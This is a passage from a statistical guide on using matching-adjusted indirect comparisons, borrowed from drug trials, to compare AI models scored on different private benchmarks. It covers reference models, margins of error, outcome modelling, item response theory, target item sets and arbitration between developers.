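The reference model should resemble the developer's model more than the rival's, since the assumption concerns only the reference model and the developer's model. Similar strength helps, but it isn't enough. In the RealSWE data, the weakest reference model gave the worst prediction for V4 Pro, but MiMo V2.5 Pro, which is almost as strong as V4 Flash, also missed by 2.9 points. V4 Flash comes from the same developer as V4 Pro, which may be why their scores fell together.

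A very weak reference model can barely reveal a hidden difference in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 3.6% of the private problems in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 10 of 276. Even on a much harder set, GPT-4o's score could fall by only 3.6 points. Similarly, if a model solves nearly everything, its score has little room to rise on an easier set.

An older reference model is less likely to have seen recent test items, but it is also more likely to score near zero on hard ones. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) included GPT-4o in its tests on SWE-bench Verified partly because the older model showed less contamination there.

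The developer should also ask how the rival selected its items. If the rival removed tasks that the reference model could solve, the reference model's score on the remaining tasks will be unusually low. Using that score as an anchor would make the rival's set look harder for the developer's model than it is.

Ideally, both sides run the reference model with the same set-up and use that set-up for their main models too. If the two companies use different agent software, the software's effect cancels only if each company's version helps its main model and the reference model equally. That assumption is risky, given how unevenly the ARC-AGI-3 adapters raised different models' scores. A developer that runs its own model with carefully tuned software and the reference model with a basic version would add the benefit of the tuning to its lead.

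Several reference models are better than one because their peculiarities partly cancel out. In the RealSWE data, predicting each model's score from the average drop of the other six gives an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a single reference model. The largest error falls from 4.0 points to 2.8. The improvement is modest because averaging can't correct for a model whose drop differs from all the others.

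With several reference models, the developer can also partly test the assumption. It can treat each reference model in turn as if it were the developer's own, predict that model's score on the rival's items from the others, and compare the prediction with the published score.

The closest precedent in AI research is *ConStat*, in which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used reference models to detect contamination. They ran 20 models on pairs of similar benchmarks and fitted a smooth curve that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other. They then looked for models that scored much higher on the original benchmark than the curve predicted. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the comparison benchmark should score 37% on the original, so an actual score of 72% suggests that 35 points are inflation.

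A developer could fit a similar curve to the reference models' reweighted scores on its own items and their published scores on the rival's, then use it to estimate its own model's score on the rival's items. The curve can show strong models losing fewer points than weak ones, so this method would not require every model to lose the same number. It would need reference models both weaker and stronger than the developer's, but few competitors publish enough scores for that. With enough shared models, the developer could also use item response theory to link the two item sets.

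Dekoninck and colleagues also resampled the reference models to see how much their result depended on the choice of models. A developer with only three or four reference models can check this by leaving out each in turn and reporting how far the anchored result moves. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest testing each reference model against the rest and removing any that look contaminated. In their method, an undetected contaminated reference model only makes it harder to show that another model is contaminated. In an anchored MAIC, it can push the result in either direction, so the developer should publish the result with and without any model it removes.

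## Calculating the difference and its margin of error

After reweighting, the developer in the invented example leads by 4 points, 66% against 62%. Both scores come from a limited number of tasks and would have been slightly different with other tasks of the same kinds. The developer can calculate the size of this chance variation in four steps:

1. **Find the standard error of the adjusted score.** For each kind of task, take the square of its share in the rival set, multiply by p(1 − p), where p is the own model's solve rate, and divide by the number of own tasks of that kind. The square root of the total is √(0.4² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 700 + 0.6² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.0179, or 1.79 points.
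2. **Find the standard error of the rival's score.** This needs only the published score and the number of items: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.0217, or 2.17 points.
3. **Combine them.** The standard error of the lead is √(1.79² + 2.17²) = 2.81 points.
4. **Multiply by 1.96** to get the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which is 5.5 points.

| Matched on (invented) | Lead | Standard error, own score | Standard error, rival score | Standard error, lead | 95% interval |
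|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.0 | 1.79 | 2.17 | 2.81 | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| Length and language | 1.4 | 1.76 | 2.17 | 2.80 | −4.1 to 6.8 |

Both intervals include zero, so the developer can't rule out that the rival model is as good or better. The intervals also cover only sampling error, not any error from a hidden difference in difficulty, a different set-up or an unknown combination of characteristics.

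The rival's 500 tasks account for about 60% of the variance in the lead. Even if the developer knew its adjusted score exactly, the margin of error would still be 4.3 points. Both sides would need almost twice as many tasks for the interval around a 4-point lead to exclude zero.

### Items as a sample or as the whole subject

The calculation treats both sets of tasks as samples from a wider pool. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential items like them. The distinction can change the conclusion even in a direct comparison, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work.

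In a MAIC, the developer must always treat its own items as a sample, because it uses them to predict results on items its model has never attempted. It can treat the rival's items as a sample too, or as the whole subject of interest if, for example, a customer cares only about how the two models compare on those 500 tasks.

In that case, the margin of error still has to account for chance in how the developer's model would do on those 500 tasks. Even if its expected score on tasks of this mix were exactly 66%, its actual score would vary with a standard error of √((0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.25) / 500), or 1.9 points. Including this variation in place of the rival's standard error gives an interval of −1.2 to 9.2 points, hardly narrower than the original. Treating the rival's 62% as exact without adding this variation would give an interval of 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero but is too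 narrow.

### Repeated runs

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The variance in its results therefore has two parts, one from differences between tasks and one from inconsistency on the same task. The size of each part can differ even between tests with the same average score. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions.

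Running each task several times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from inconsistency between runs. If that part is half the variance for both short and long tasks in the invented example, five runs per task would lower the standard error of the adjusted score from 1.8 points to 1.4, and the margin of error for the lead from 5.5 points to 5.0. A developer that counted the 5,000 results as 5,000 separate tasks would get a standard error of 0.8 points, which is far too small.

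If the competitor averaged its score over several runs, the formula in step 2 overestimates the standard error. The developer can still use the result as a cautious estimate when the competitor doesn't publish a standard error.

### Related items

Tasks from the same code repository may tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. If each group has m items and the correlation between results in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly:

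1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose both sets in the invented example contain ten tasks from each repository, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1.9 times as large, and the interval for the lead widens to between −3.6 and 11.6 points.

The developer can estimate this effect in its own results by treating each repository as a single unit. For the rival's items, it needs to know at least how many repositories the tasks came from. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that grouping doesn't solve the problem if the groups are related, as two repositories by the same programmers might be.

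Step 3 assumes that the two scores vary independently. This may be wrong if both benchmarks took tasks from the same repositories.

### Uncertainty in the published profile

The calculation treats the profile of 40% short and 60% long tasks as fixed. This is correct if the comparison is only about the rival's 500 tasks, because the profile describes them exactly. If those tasks are a sample from a wider pool, the share of long tasks in the pool could differ from 60% by about 4 points either way.

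According to *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, treating the profile as fixed may be reasonable when the other study is large, but can otherwise make intervals too narrow. Here the effect is small. Each extra percentage point of long tasks lowers the adjusted score by 0.4 points, so allowing for uncertainty in the profile would raise the margin for the lead from 5.5 points to at most 5.8, as long as the rival model does no better on long tasks than on short ones. If the rival model's score drops as much on long tasks as the developer's does, the margin would shrink to 5.2, because a change in the mix would move both scores together.

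### The sandwich formula and the bootstrap

The calculation by hand is easy because there are only two kinds of task. With more characteristics, analysts usually choose between a formula and repeated resampling. The usual formula is the *sandwich estimator*, named for its matrix form, in which a term for the observed errors sits between two copies of another term. For a weighted score s, it is:

standard error = √(Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − s)²) / Σ wᵢ

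This gives 1.91 points in the invented example instead of 1.79, because the formula treats the weights as fixed, as most implementations do. The developer would recalculate the weights for a new sample of tasks, so long tasks would again make up exactly 60% of the weighted set, but the formula wrongly allows for variation in that share. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* reports that such formulas have given standard errors that were too large in some studies and too small in others.

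The *bootstrap* avoids this problem by repeating the whole calculation:

1. Draw 1,000 tasks at random from the developer's 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the weights to match the published profile.
3. Calculate the weighted score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error of the adjusted score.
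5. Combine it with the rival's standard error as before.

If the tasks come in related groups, the developer should draw whole groups instead of single tasks.

A third method uses the ordinary formula for the standard error of a percentage but replaces the number of items with the effective sample size. With length alone, this is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 700), or 1.79 points, which happens to match the calculation by hand. With length and language, it gives 1.89 points, compared with 1.76 by hand.

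All these methods work well when the two sets overlap strongly, but problems have appeared in medical simulations where they don't. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues tested the sandwich formula in 162 scenarios for anchored comparisons. With 150 patients in the company's trial and poor overlap, the formula's 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time. MAIC's estimates were nearly unbiased, so the low coverage came from the standard errors.

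The bootstrap doesn't always estimate the variance better than the sandwich formula. *Uncertain About Uncertainty in Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons (MAIC)?* (Chandler and Proskorovsky, 2023) compared the methods in 18 scenarios. In six of these, overlap was so poor that weighting reduced the effective sample size by about 77%. The bootstrap understated the variance in four of those six, and the sandwich formula did so in three. Using the weights without correcting for the smaller effective sample size understated it in all six. The method based on effective sample size was accurate in 17 of the 18 scenarios.

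Chandler and Proskorovsky's larger study, *Uncertain about Uncertainty in Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons?* (2024), covered 108 scenarios, including unanchored comparisons. They again found that using the effective sample size gave accurate results in most scenarios, despite its theoretical weaknesses. Small-sample corrections greatly improved the sandwich formula, while the bootstrap was unstable when a small sample had poor overlap.

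The bootstrap can also produce intervals that are too wide. In one set of simulations in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, with about 100 patients in the company's trial, MAIC's bootstrap intervals were on average about 40% wider than the actual variation in its estimates required. With about 500 patients, they were about the right width. But for a related kind of weighting, which adjusts for differences between treatment groups, Austin (2022) found in *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting* that the bootstrap was more accurate than formulas in many settings with 1,000 people or fewer.

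Resampling can fail when a few items carry much of the weight. Suppose only three of the developer's 1,000 tasks take over eight hours, compared with 20% of the rival's. About 5% of bootstrap samples would contain none of the three, so no weights could make those samples match the rival's profile. If the model normally solves 30% of such tasks, there is also about a one-in-three chance that it fails all three. Resampling three failures produces only failures, so the bootstrap would then give a success rate of exactly zero on very long tasks.

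In the main invented example, where the effective sample size is 700 out of 1,000, the choice of method hardly matters. If weighting reduces the effective sample size by three quarters, the developer should calculate the interval by more than one method and report the widest.

### Predicting success instead of weighting items

The developer can also estimate its model's score on the rival's items without weights. It fits a statistical model, called an *outcome model*, that predicts success from an item's characteristics, then averages the predictions over the rival's mix of items. Statisticians call this *G-computation*.

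For a yes-or-no result, the usual choice is *logistic regression*, which predicts the log odds of success. With x = 0 for a short task and x = 1 for a long one, the invented results give:

log odds of success = 2.2 − 2.2x

This predicts 90% for a short task and 50% for a long one. Averaging these predictions over the rival's mix of tasks gives 66%, the same result as MAIC.

A common mistake is to average the characteristic before applying the formula. Because 60% of the rival's tasks are long, an analyst might set x = 0.6, which gives log odds of 0.88 and a success rate of 70.7%. The developer's lead would then appear to be 8.7 points, with an interval of about 3.2 to 14.2, and an inconclusive result would look like a clear win.

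Treating every task in the rival's set as 60% long is a mistake. The logistic formula is curved, so the success rate at the average length differs from the average success rate. The two would be equal with a straight-line formula, such as 90% minus 40 points for a long task.

A similar problem affected an older medical method, *simulated treatment comparison*. Analysts conventionally put the other trial's average patient characteristics into a regression and used the resulting treatment effect. That effect applies to patients with given characteristics, but the competitor normally publishes an effect for its whole trial population, and the two can differ for odds and similar measures. *Parametric G‐computation for compatible indirect treatment comparisons with limited individual patient data* proposes averaging predictions over the population to make the two effects comparable.

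The bias can be large. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues tested 162 scenarios, and the conventional method had a troublesome bias (more than half the estimate's standard error) in 71 of them. An anchored comparison without any adjustment had a troublesome bias in 147 scenarios, and MAIC had none.

When there are several characteristics, the developer also has to assume how they combine in the rival's items. It can do this by simulating at least 1,000 or so items that match the published averages and have the same correlations as its own items.

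If the developer's set is missing some kinds of item that the rival's set has, the interval from G-computation usually doesn't include the uncertainty from extending the formula to those kinds.

### Combining weights and predictions

MAIC can be wrong if its formula for the weights is wrong, and G-computation if its outcome model is wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two and, with enough data and no hidden differences, approaches the right answer if either formula is correct. The version in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* is:

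adjusted score = average prediction for the rival's items + Σ vᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted chance of success on the developer's own item i, and vᵢ is that item's MAIC weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The last term is the weighted average of the prediction errors on these items.

Suppose the developer used a very poor outcome model that predicted 78% for every task. The average prediction for the rival's items would be 78%. But the AI model scores 12 points higher than this on short tasks and 28 points lower on long ones, so the weighted error is 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 28 = −12 points. Adding this error to 78% gives the correct 66%.

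If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the correction is zero instead. Predictions of 90% for short tasks and 50% for long ones have an average error of zero for each kind, so the score stays at 66% whatever the weights are.

The paper tested this by simulating four situations, each with 10,000 datasets. The table gives the average error in log odds when each dataset had 1,000 patients, split about equally between the two trials. The true treatment difference was between 1.07 and 1.22.

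| Correct formula | No adjustment | MAIC | G-computation | Doubly robust MAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.604 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Weights only | 0.226 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Outcome model only | −0.039 | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Neither | 0.495 | 0.546 | 0.512 | 0.482 |

The doubly robust version was almost unbiased whenever at least one formula was right, and it lost little precision. When both formulas were right, its standard error was 0.170, compared with 0.172 for MAIC and 0.150 for G-computation.

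When the formula for the weights was wrong, ordinary MAIC did worse than no adjustment. In the third situation, the unadjusted comparison happened to be nearly right, and MAIC moved the estimate away from the true value.

When both formulas were wrong, no method worked, and more data made the intervals more misleading. MAIC's 95% intervals contained the true value 79% of the time with 200 patients in total, but only 17% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals were narrower but still centred on the wrong value.

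Another way to combine the methods is to fit the outcome model with MAIC weights and then average its predictions. In the simulations, this approach was also doubly robust with ordinary logistic regression, but not with a less common alternative. A developer who takes this approach should therefore use logistic regression when items are scored as solved or not solved.

The paper also applied the methods to artificial data on lung cancer patients. The unadjusted difference was 1.67 in log odds, while MAIC, G-computation and the doubly robust version all gave about 1.33. Their agreement suggests the choice of formula matters little in that case. It doesn't rule out a difference between the patient groups in some other characteristic, because all three methods adjusted for the same four.

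### Anchored comparisons and two-stage MAIC

An anchored comparison uses four scores instead of two, which usually makes it less precise. Its standard error depends on whether the models tend to solve the same tasks. In the invented example, the anchored result was −2 points. The margin of error would be about 5.2 points if the reference model solved only tasks that the stronger model in each set also solved, and about 7.5 points if the models' successes were unrelated within each kind of task.

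The developer can calculate its own part of the margin of error from the difference between its model's result and the reference model's result on each task. For the other part, it needs the standard error of the rival's lead over the reference model, which the rival can publish without revealing any tasks.

In medicine, anchored comparisons have another source of error that benchmarks can avoid. Each patient in a trial gets either the new drug or the comparator, and by chance one group may be healthier. *Two-stage MAIC* corrects for this. It first uses each patient's characteristics to estimate their probability of receiving the treatment they got. It then divides the patient's MAIC weight by that probability, which makes the two groups more alike.

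*Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (Remiro-Azócar, 2022) tested the method in simulated trials. With 140 patients in the company's trial and strong overlap, the method reduced the standard error by 25%, from 0.516 to 0.386. With poor overlap, the reduction was only 8%, from 0.767 to 0.703, because a few heavily weighted patients caused most of the variation.

Limiting the largest weights helped more with poor overlap, lowering the standard error of ordinary MAIC to 0.563, but it raised the size of the average error from 0.04 to 0.16. Combining both techniques gave the most precise estimates, with a similar average error.

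The extra stage in two-stage MAIC corrects chance differences between the two groups of tasks, so it has nothing to correct if a developer runs its model and the reference model on the same tasks. Two-stage MAIC could help if the developer had saved money by running each model on a different random half of its tasks. Running both models on the same half would normally be better, because it removes those differences completely.

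### Linking the two sets with item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of items together. It can replace MAIC if the two item sets have enough in common, and it doesn't need a list of item characteristics. If several models have attempted both sets, their results show how much harder one set is, including any difference caused by characteristics that nobody recorded.

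This comparison requires shared items or models because the difficulty scale has no natural zero. Stretching the scale can also leave the predicted success rates unchanged if the discriminations change to compensate. A version that estimates discrimination therefore needs at least two shared models of different ability, or shared items.

If all items in each set were equally hard and equally discriminating, a single reference model would be enough to link the sets, and the result would be the same as an anchored comparison in log odds. With more shared models, item response theory can account for items that differ in difficulty and discrimination.

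This requires item-level results from several models on both sets. The competitor could release these results without the questions, or let an independent organisation analyse both sets.

Even with those results, the estimates may be unreliable. The standard software was designed for exams, which typically have many more test takers and far fewer questions than AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions, using item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they sometimes ranked models and estimated item properties unreliably when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

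Both conditions are likely when a developer compares two private benchmarks. Few models will have results on both sets, and many of those that do may be closely related and have similar abilities. Running one model many times doesn't solve this because, as Takayama and Shimizu explain, repeated queries can reduce the noise in a model's results but don't add independent test takers.

One proposal is to use the probability each model gives to the correct option, which provides more information than just whether its answer is right. In simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates of item properties more than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. This works best for multiple-choice questions. Some companies don't reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may not have one that can be used directly.

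Linking also requires comparable test conditions. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public leaderboards' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and found that the estimated abilities shifted systematically with how each leaderboard ran the test. As in an anchored comparison, the effect of a change in set-up cancels out only if it is the same for every model.

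## Choosing whose items the result describes

In the invented example, the 4-point lead (66% against 62%) applies to a set with the rival's mix of 40% short and 60% long tasks. MAIC reweights the developer's items to resemble the rival's, so it estimates how the two models compare on items like the rival's. A comparison's *target item set* is the collection of items it applies to. This can be an existing benchmark or a hypothetical set, such as all the coding tasks a customer will have next year. The medical equivalent is the target population, which Phillippo and colleagues recommend stating for every comparison.

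### How both developers can win

The competitor can use MAIC in the other direction, with item-level results for its own model and the developer's published 78%. Suppose the rival model solves 98% of short tasks (196 of 200) and 38% of long ones (114 of 300), and there are no hidden differences between the sets. To match the developer's mix, the competitor gives each short task a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and each long task a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The rival model's score rises from 62% to 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 38% = 80%, which is 2 points above the developer's model.

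| Target item set (invented) | Short tasks | Developer's model | Rival model | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's mix | 40% | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| A mix between the two | 60% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| The developer's mix | 70% | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

Both calculations are correct. The developer's model is better at long tasks, which make up most of the competitor's set, while the rival model is better at short tasks, which make up most of the developer's set. If s is the share of short tasks, the developer's lead in points is:

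(50 + 40s) − (38 + 60s) = 12 − 20s

With so few tasks, neither company's lead exceeds its margin of error. But running more tasks of the same kinds would only make each company more confident that it had won.

### Two medical cases

Drug companies have already had this kind of dispute. At a rheumatology congress in London in June 2016, two speakers in a row used MAIC to compare the same two drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. According to MDedge's *Pharma jousts statistically for an ankylosing spondylitis edge*, the first analysis, funded by Novartis, which sells secukinumab, found secukinumab better overall. The second, funded by AbbVie, which sells adalimumab, found the drugs about equally effective and adalimumab cheaper per patient who responded. A rheumatologist in the audience, Robert Landewé, complained that such models "squeeze the data until they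 confess" and challenged the companies to run a trial comparing the drugs directly.

Each company had patient records only from its own trials, so each matched its patients to those in the other company's trials. Phillippo and colleagues point out that each company was implicitly treating its competitor's trial as more representative than its own.

The two analyses conflicted for reasons besides their different target populations. *The possibilities and results of indirect comparison of biological agents in ankylosing spondylitis* (Erdes, 2016), a Novartis-supported article, compared them. Age and sex were the only characteristics that both analyses matched. AbbVie looked at the first 16 weeks and Novartis at up to a year. Both found similar results at week 12, and secukinumab's advantage appeared later. At week 24, 72% of patients on secukinumab had reached a standard measure of improvement,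 compared with 51% on adalimumab.

*An Overview of Adalimumab Therapy for Ankylosing Spondylitis* reports a similar pattern in a later Novartis analysis with more patients. The analysis found no difference between secukinumab and adalimumab up to week 12, while both could still be compared with a placebo. Secukinumab was ahead at weeks 16 and 24, when only an unanchored comparison was possible, so the change of method may explain some of its advantage.

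*A critical assessment of matching-adjusted indirect comparisons in relation to target populations* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the target population with an invented example of two trials, each with 1,200 patients. One trial compares drug A with a placebo, and the other compares drug B with the same placebo. Only one characteristic, whether a patient is Black, changes how well the drugs work. A third of the patients in drug A's trial are Black, compared with two thirds in drug B's.

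| Share of patients who survive (invented by Jiang and colleagues) | Drug A | Drug B | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Other patients | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Mix in drug A's trial | 43% | 53% | 20% |
| Mix in drug B's trial | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Half Black, half other | 55% | 55% | 25% |

Each company has results by group only for its own drug. Company A matches its patients to drug B's trial and finds drug A better by 0.42 in log odds. Company B matches its patients to drug A's trial and finds drug B better by 0.40. Both results are statistically significant, and both companies adjusted for the right characteristic. Jiang and colleagues call this the "MAIC paradox".

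Fang and He (2026), in *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, reworked the example for a population that the two trials share, in which half the people are Black. In that population, each drug beats the placebo by 1.30 in log odds, so the difference between them is zero.

### Which comparisons companies publish

The paradox can also leave each company behind in its own comparison. Suppose the developer in the invented AI example had the mostly long set and the competitor had the mostly short one, so that each benchmark suited its owner's model. The developer would trail 78% to 80% after matching the competitor's mix, and the competitor would trail 62% to 66% after matching the developer's, so neither would have much reason to publish its result.

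Published comparisons therefore may not be typical of all those that companies run. *The need for comparative data in spondyloarthritis* (Choy, Baraliakos and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 MAICs on ankylosing spondylitis and a related form of arthritis. Novartis sponsored 17 and AbbVie four, and all 21 took their detailed records from trials of the sponsor's own drug.

Cassidy, Harte and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of relative-efficacy estimate(s)*, checked whether published MAIC results tend to favour the drug with patient records. They compared 168 MAIC results with unweighted comparisons of the same trials. Reweighting moved the result towards that drug in 109 cases and towards the other drug in 53, and made no difference in six. In an analysis with one result per publication, the median shift was a modest 16% of the distance from the unweighted estimate to the edge of its confidence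 interval.

Changing the target population can move a result in either direction, so it doesn't explain this pattern by itself. Companies may have chosen characteristics that helped their drug, or left unfavourable analyses unpublished. Some of the adjustments may also have corrected real biases.

### Agreeing on a shared target

Fang and He, who work for AbbVie, propose that an independent arbitrator make both companies use the same target. They recommend *overlap weights*, which give each item a weight equal to the probability that an item like it belongs to the other set. If the developer has a items of some kind and the competitor has b, the weighted totals are:

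developer's items: a × b/(a + b)

competitor's items: b × a/(a + b)

Each kind of item has the same total weight in both sets, so the weighted sets have the same mix. In the invented AI example, each set counts as about 156 short tasks and 150 long ones, or 51% short. On this mix, the developer's model scores 70.4% and the rival model 68.5%, a lead of 1.8 points when calculated from the unrounded scores.

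If the companies are willing to share the characteristics of each item, the procedure has five steps:

1. Both companies send the arbitrator a list of their items' characteristics, without the questions or results.
2. The arbitrator pools the lists and estimates the probability that each item belongs to one set or the other, usually by logistic regression.
3. The arbitrator sends each company the overlap weights for its own items.
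4. Each company calculates its model's weighted score and standard error, and sends them back.
5. The arbitrator subtracts one score from the other and combines the standard errors.

If the companies won't share even the characteristics, the arbitrator can specify a program for simulating items and a formula for the weights. Each company uses the other's published profile to simulate a list of the other's items, calculates its own overlap weights and reports its weighted score. With only one yes-or-no characteristic, as in the invented example, the profile contains all the information needed, so both procedures give the same answer. With more characteristics, each company may have to guess how the other's items combine them, so the two weighted sets may not match exactly.

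Overlap weights can also make the estimate more precise, because they are never above 1. Fang and He simulated 1,000 pairs of trials with 600 patients in each. Ordinary MAIC reduced the effective sample size to about 50 for one company and 62 for the other, while overlap weights kept it at about 270 for each. The standard error was between 0.43 and 0.49 with ordinary MAIC and 0.21 with overlap weights. Each company's MAIC favoured its own drug in 65% of the pairs, but this is weak evidence of how often the paradox occurs in practice, because Fang and He had made two of the three characteristics affect the drugs in opposite ways.

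The shared mix depends partly on the size of each set. If the developer expanded its set to 10,000 tasks without changing the mix, the shared target would move from 51% short tasks to 42%, close to the competitor's 40%. Its lead would grow from 1.8 points to 3.7, even though neither model had improved. An arbitrator could prevent this by treating the sets as equal in size, which gives a target of 56% short tasks and a lead of 0.8 points.

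Overlap weights don't remove unrecorded differences between the two sets of tasks. If the rival's long tasks are harder than the developer's for some unrecorded reason, the comparison is still unfair to the rival's model.

### Who could arbitrate between AI developers

In drug assessment, the natural arbitrator is the agency that reviews both companies' submissions. No equivalent agency can require AI developers to take part. METR, the ARC Prize Foundation or the US standards agency NIST could do the calculations, but the developers would have to volunteer. A large customer, such as a government department choosing between two models, might have more influence because it could require developers to take part as a condition of the contract.

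The developers would have to share or agree on:

- **The characteristics of each item**, or at least a profile, using the same definitions of terms such as "long".
- **The test settings**, including the number of attempts and the treatment of crashed runs. Fang and He similarly want the arbitrator to ensure that both drug companies handle events that disrupt treatment in the same way.
- **The weighted scores and standard errors**, with enough detail for the arbitrator to check them.

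Jiang and colleagues go further and propose giving a trusted authority anonymised patient records from both trials. Until that happens, they suggest *federated* analysis, in which each company runs an agreed calculation on its own data and shares only summary statistics.

Developers that cooperate this closely may not need overlap weights, because they could publish their scores by task length. Arbitration is more useful when there are so many characteristics that a full breakdown would leave only a few items in each category. An arbitrator that both developers trusted with their questions could run both models on both sets.

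### When neither benchmark resembles the intended use

Arbitration settles a dispute between two developers, but the shared mix is a statistical compromise that may not match any customer's work. Suppose 85% of a customer's coding tasks are short. The developer's model would solve 84% of a set with that mix, and the rival model would solve 89%. The customer should prefer the rival model, even though both the original MAIC and the arbitrated comparison put the developer's model ahead.

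The customer can't tell this from the published figures. If the developer publishes its results by task length, the customer can reweight them to its own mix, but for the rival it has only the published 62%. Even if the rival model does at least as well on short tasks as on long ones, its score on the customer's mix could be between 62% and 90.5%. The developer's model could be anywhere from 22 points ahead to 6.5 points behind.

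Medical researchers often have the same problem. According to *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (Chandler and Ishak, 2026), companies routinely estimate a difference between drugs in the competitor's trial population, then use that estimate in a cost-effectiveness calculation for a different population. This second step needs its own justification, which companies rarely give.

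*Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* (2026) proposes estimating the difference directly in the population that matters for the decision. The method still assumes that each drug's effect on patients with given characteristics is the same in that population as in the trials, and that the populations overlap. A customer with access to both AI models can avoid these assumptions by testing the models on a sample of its own tasks.

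### When a lead carries over to other items

Without such a test, applying a MAIC result to a different target requires what Phillippo and colleagues call the *shared effect modifier assumption*. In medicine, it means the same patient characteristics change the effects of both drugs, and by the same amount. For two AI models compared in percentage points, it means moving from one kind of item to another changes both models' scores by the same number of points.

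If the rival model solved 86% of short tasks and 46% of long ones, it would still score 62% on its own set. Both models would then do 40 points worse on long tasks than on short ones, so the developer's model would lead by 4 points on any mix. If the rival instead solved 98% and 38%, it would also score 62%, but it would do 60 points worse on long tasks than on short ones, so the lead would depend on the mix.

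Phillippo and colleagues suggest that the assumption is more plausible for drugs of the same class. It is harder to justify for secukinumab and adalimumab, which act on different parts of the immune system. It is probably also safer for two versions of one developer's model than for models from different companies, which may have different strengths. On BioMysteryBench, for example, Mythos 5.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by much more on the problems that human experts could not solve, so a lead measured on one mix of problems would not hold on another.

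Jiang and colleagues note that nobody can test the assumption statistically with detailed records from only one of two trials. The developer's item-level results show how much its own model's score falls on long tasks, but not how much the rival's does. The rival could settle the question by publishing separate scores for short and long tasks.

The choice of scale also matters. Guidance from Britain's NICE and from the European Union treats the shared effect modifier assumption as enough to carry a result to another population. Chandler and Ishak show that it is generally not enough for odds ratios calculated over a whole population, because a change in the mix of groups can alter the overall ratio even when the ratio is the same within every group.

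## How accurate the method has been where it could be checked

Most MAICs are hard to check because companies use the method when nobody has run a direct comparison. Researchers can measure its accuracy only when they can predict a result from a summary and then look up the true result. The cases most like AI benchmarks come from medicine, where researchers have predicted how well a statistical model would work on patients in another database.

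### Predicting a medical model's performance elsewhere

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's risk of a stroke. A model developed on one group of patients often does worse on another, but privacy rules and commercial interests can prevent researchers from testing it on the second group. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) proposed estimating the model's performance on that group from a published summary of it. They reweight the patients whose data they have so that the weighted group matches the summary, using weights of the same form as MAIC's, and then calculate the model's performance on the weighted group.

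The measure of performance was AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't. The first tests used simulated patients, each with ten characteristics. The summary of the second group gave the mean and variance of each characteristic but no correlations between them.

| Shift in the unreported correlations | AUC in first group | True AUC in second group | Average error of the estimate |
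|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 |

Without weights, the prediction would have been about 0.11 too high in every row. Reweighting removed about 90% of that error when the correlations shifted little, but only about 60% when they shifted a lot. A developer has the same problem when the rival's profile lacks a cross-table. The weights also became more uneven as the error grew, which gave some warning.

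El-Hay and Yanover then used British medical records to predict which patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, would need surgery or die within three years. In one test they trained the model on patients aged 64 or under and estimated its performance on older ones. They left age out of the matching, partly to imitate a hidden difference between the groups. Surgery or death was much more common in the older group (31% against 8%), but the estimates were still close to the true AUC. They also used English patients to estimate performance in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and these estimates were much more accurate than the unadjusted English figures.

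All those patients came from one database. A harder test used three existing scores for stroke risk in women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Another team had already published how well the scores worked in several databases, along with a summary of the patients in each. El-Hay and Yanover reweighted their British patients to match each summary. For one of the scores, ATRIA, the 95% confidence interval contained the true AUC in only three of six databases. In two of the other three, the estimate was closer to the true AUC than the unadjusted British figure was.

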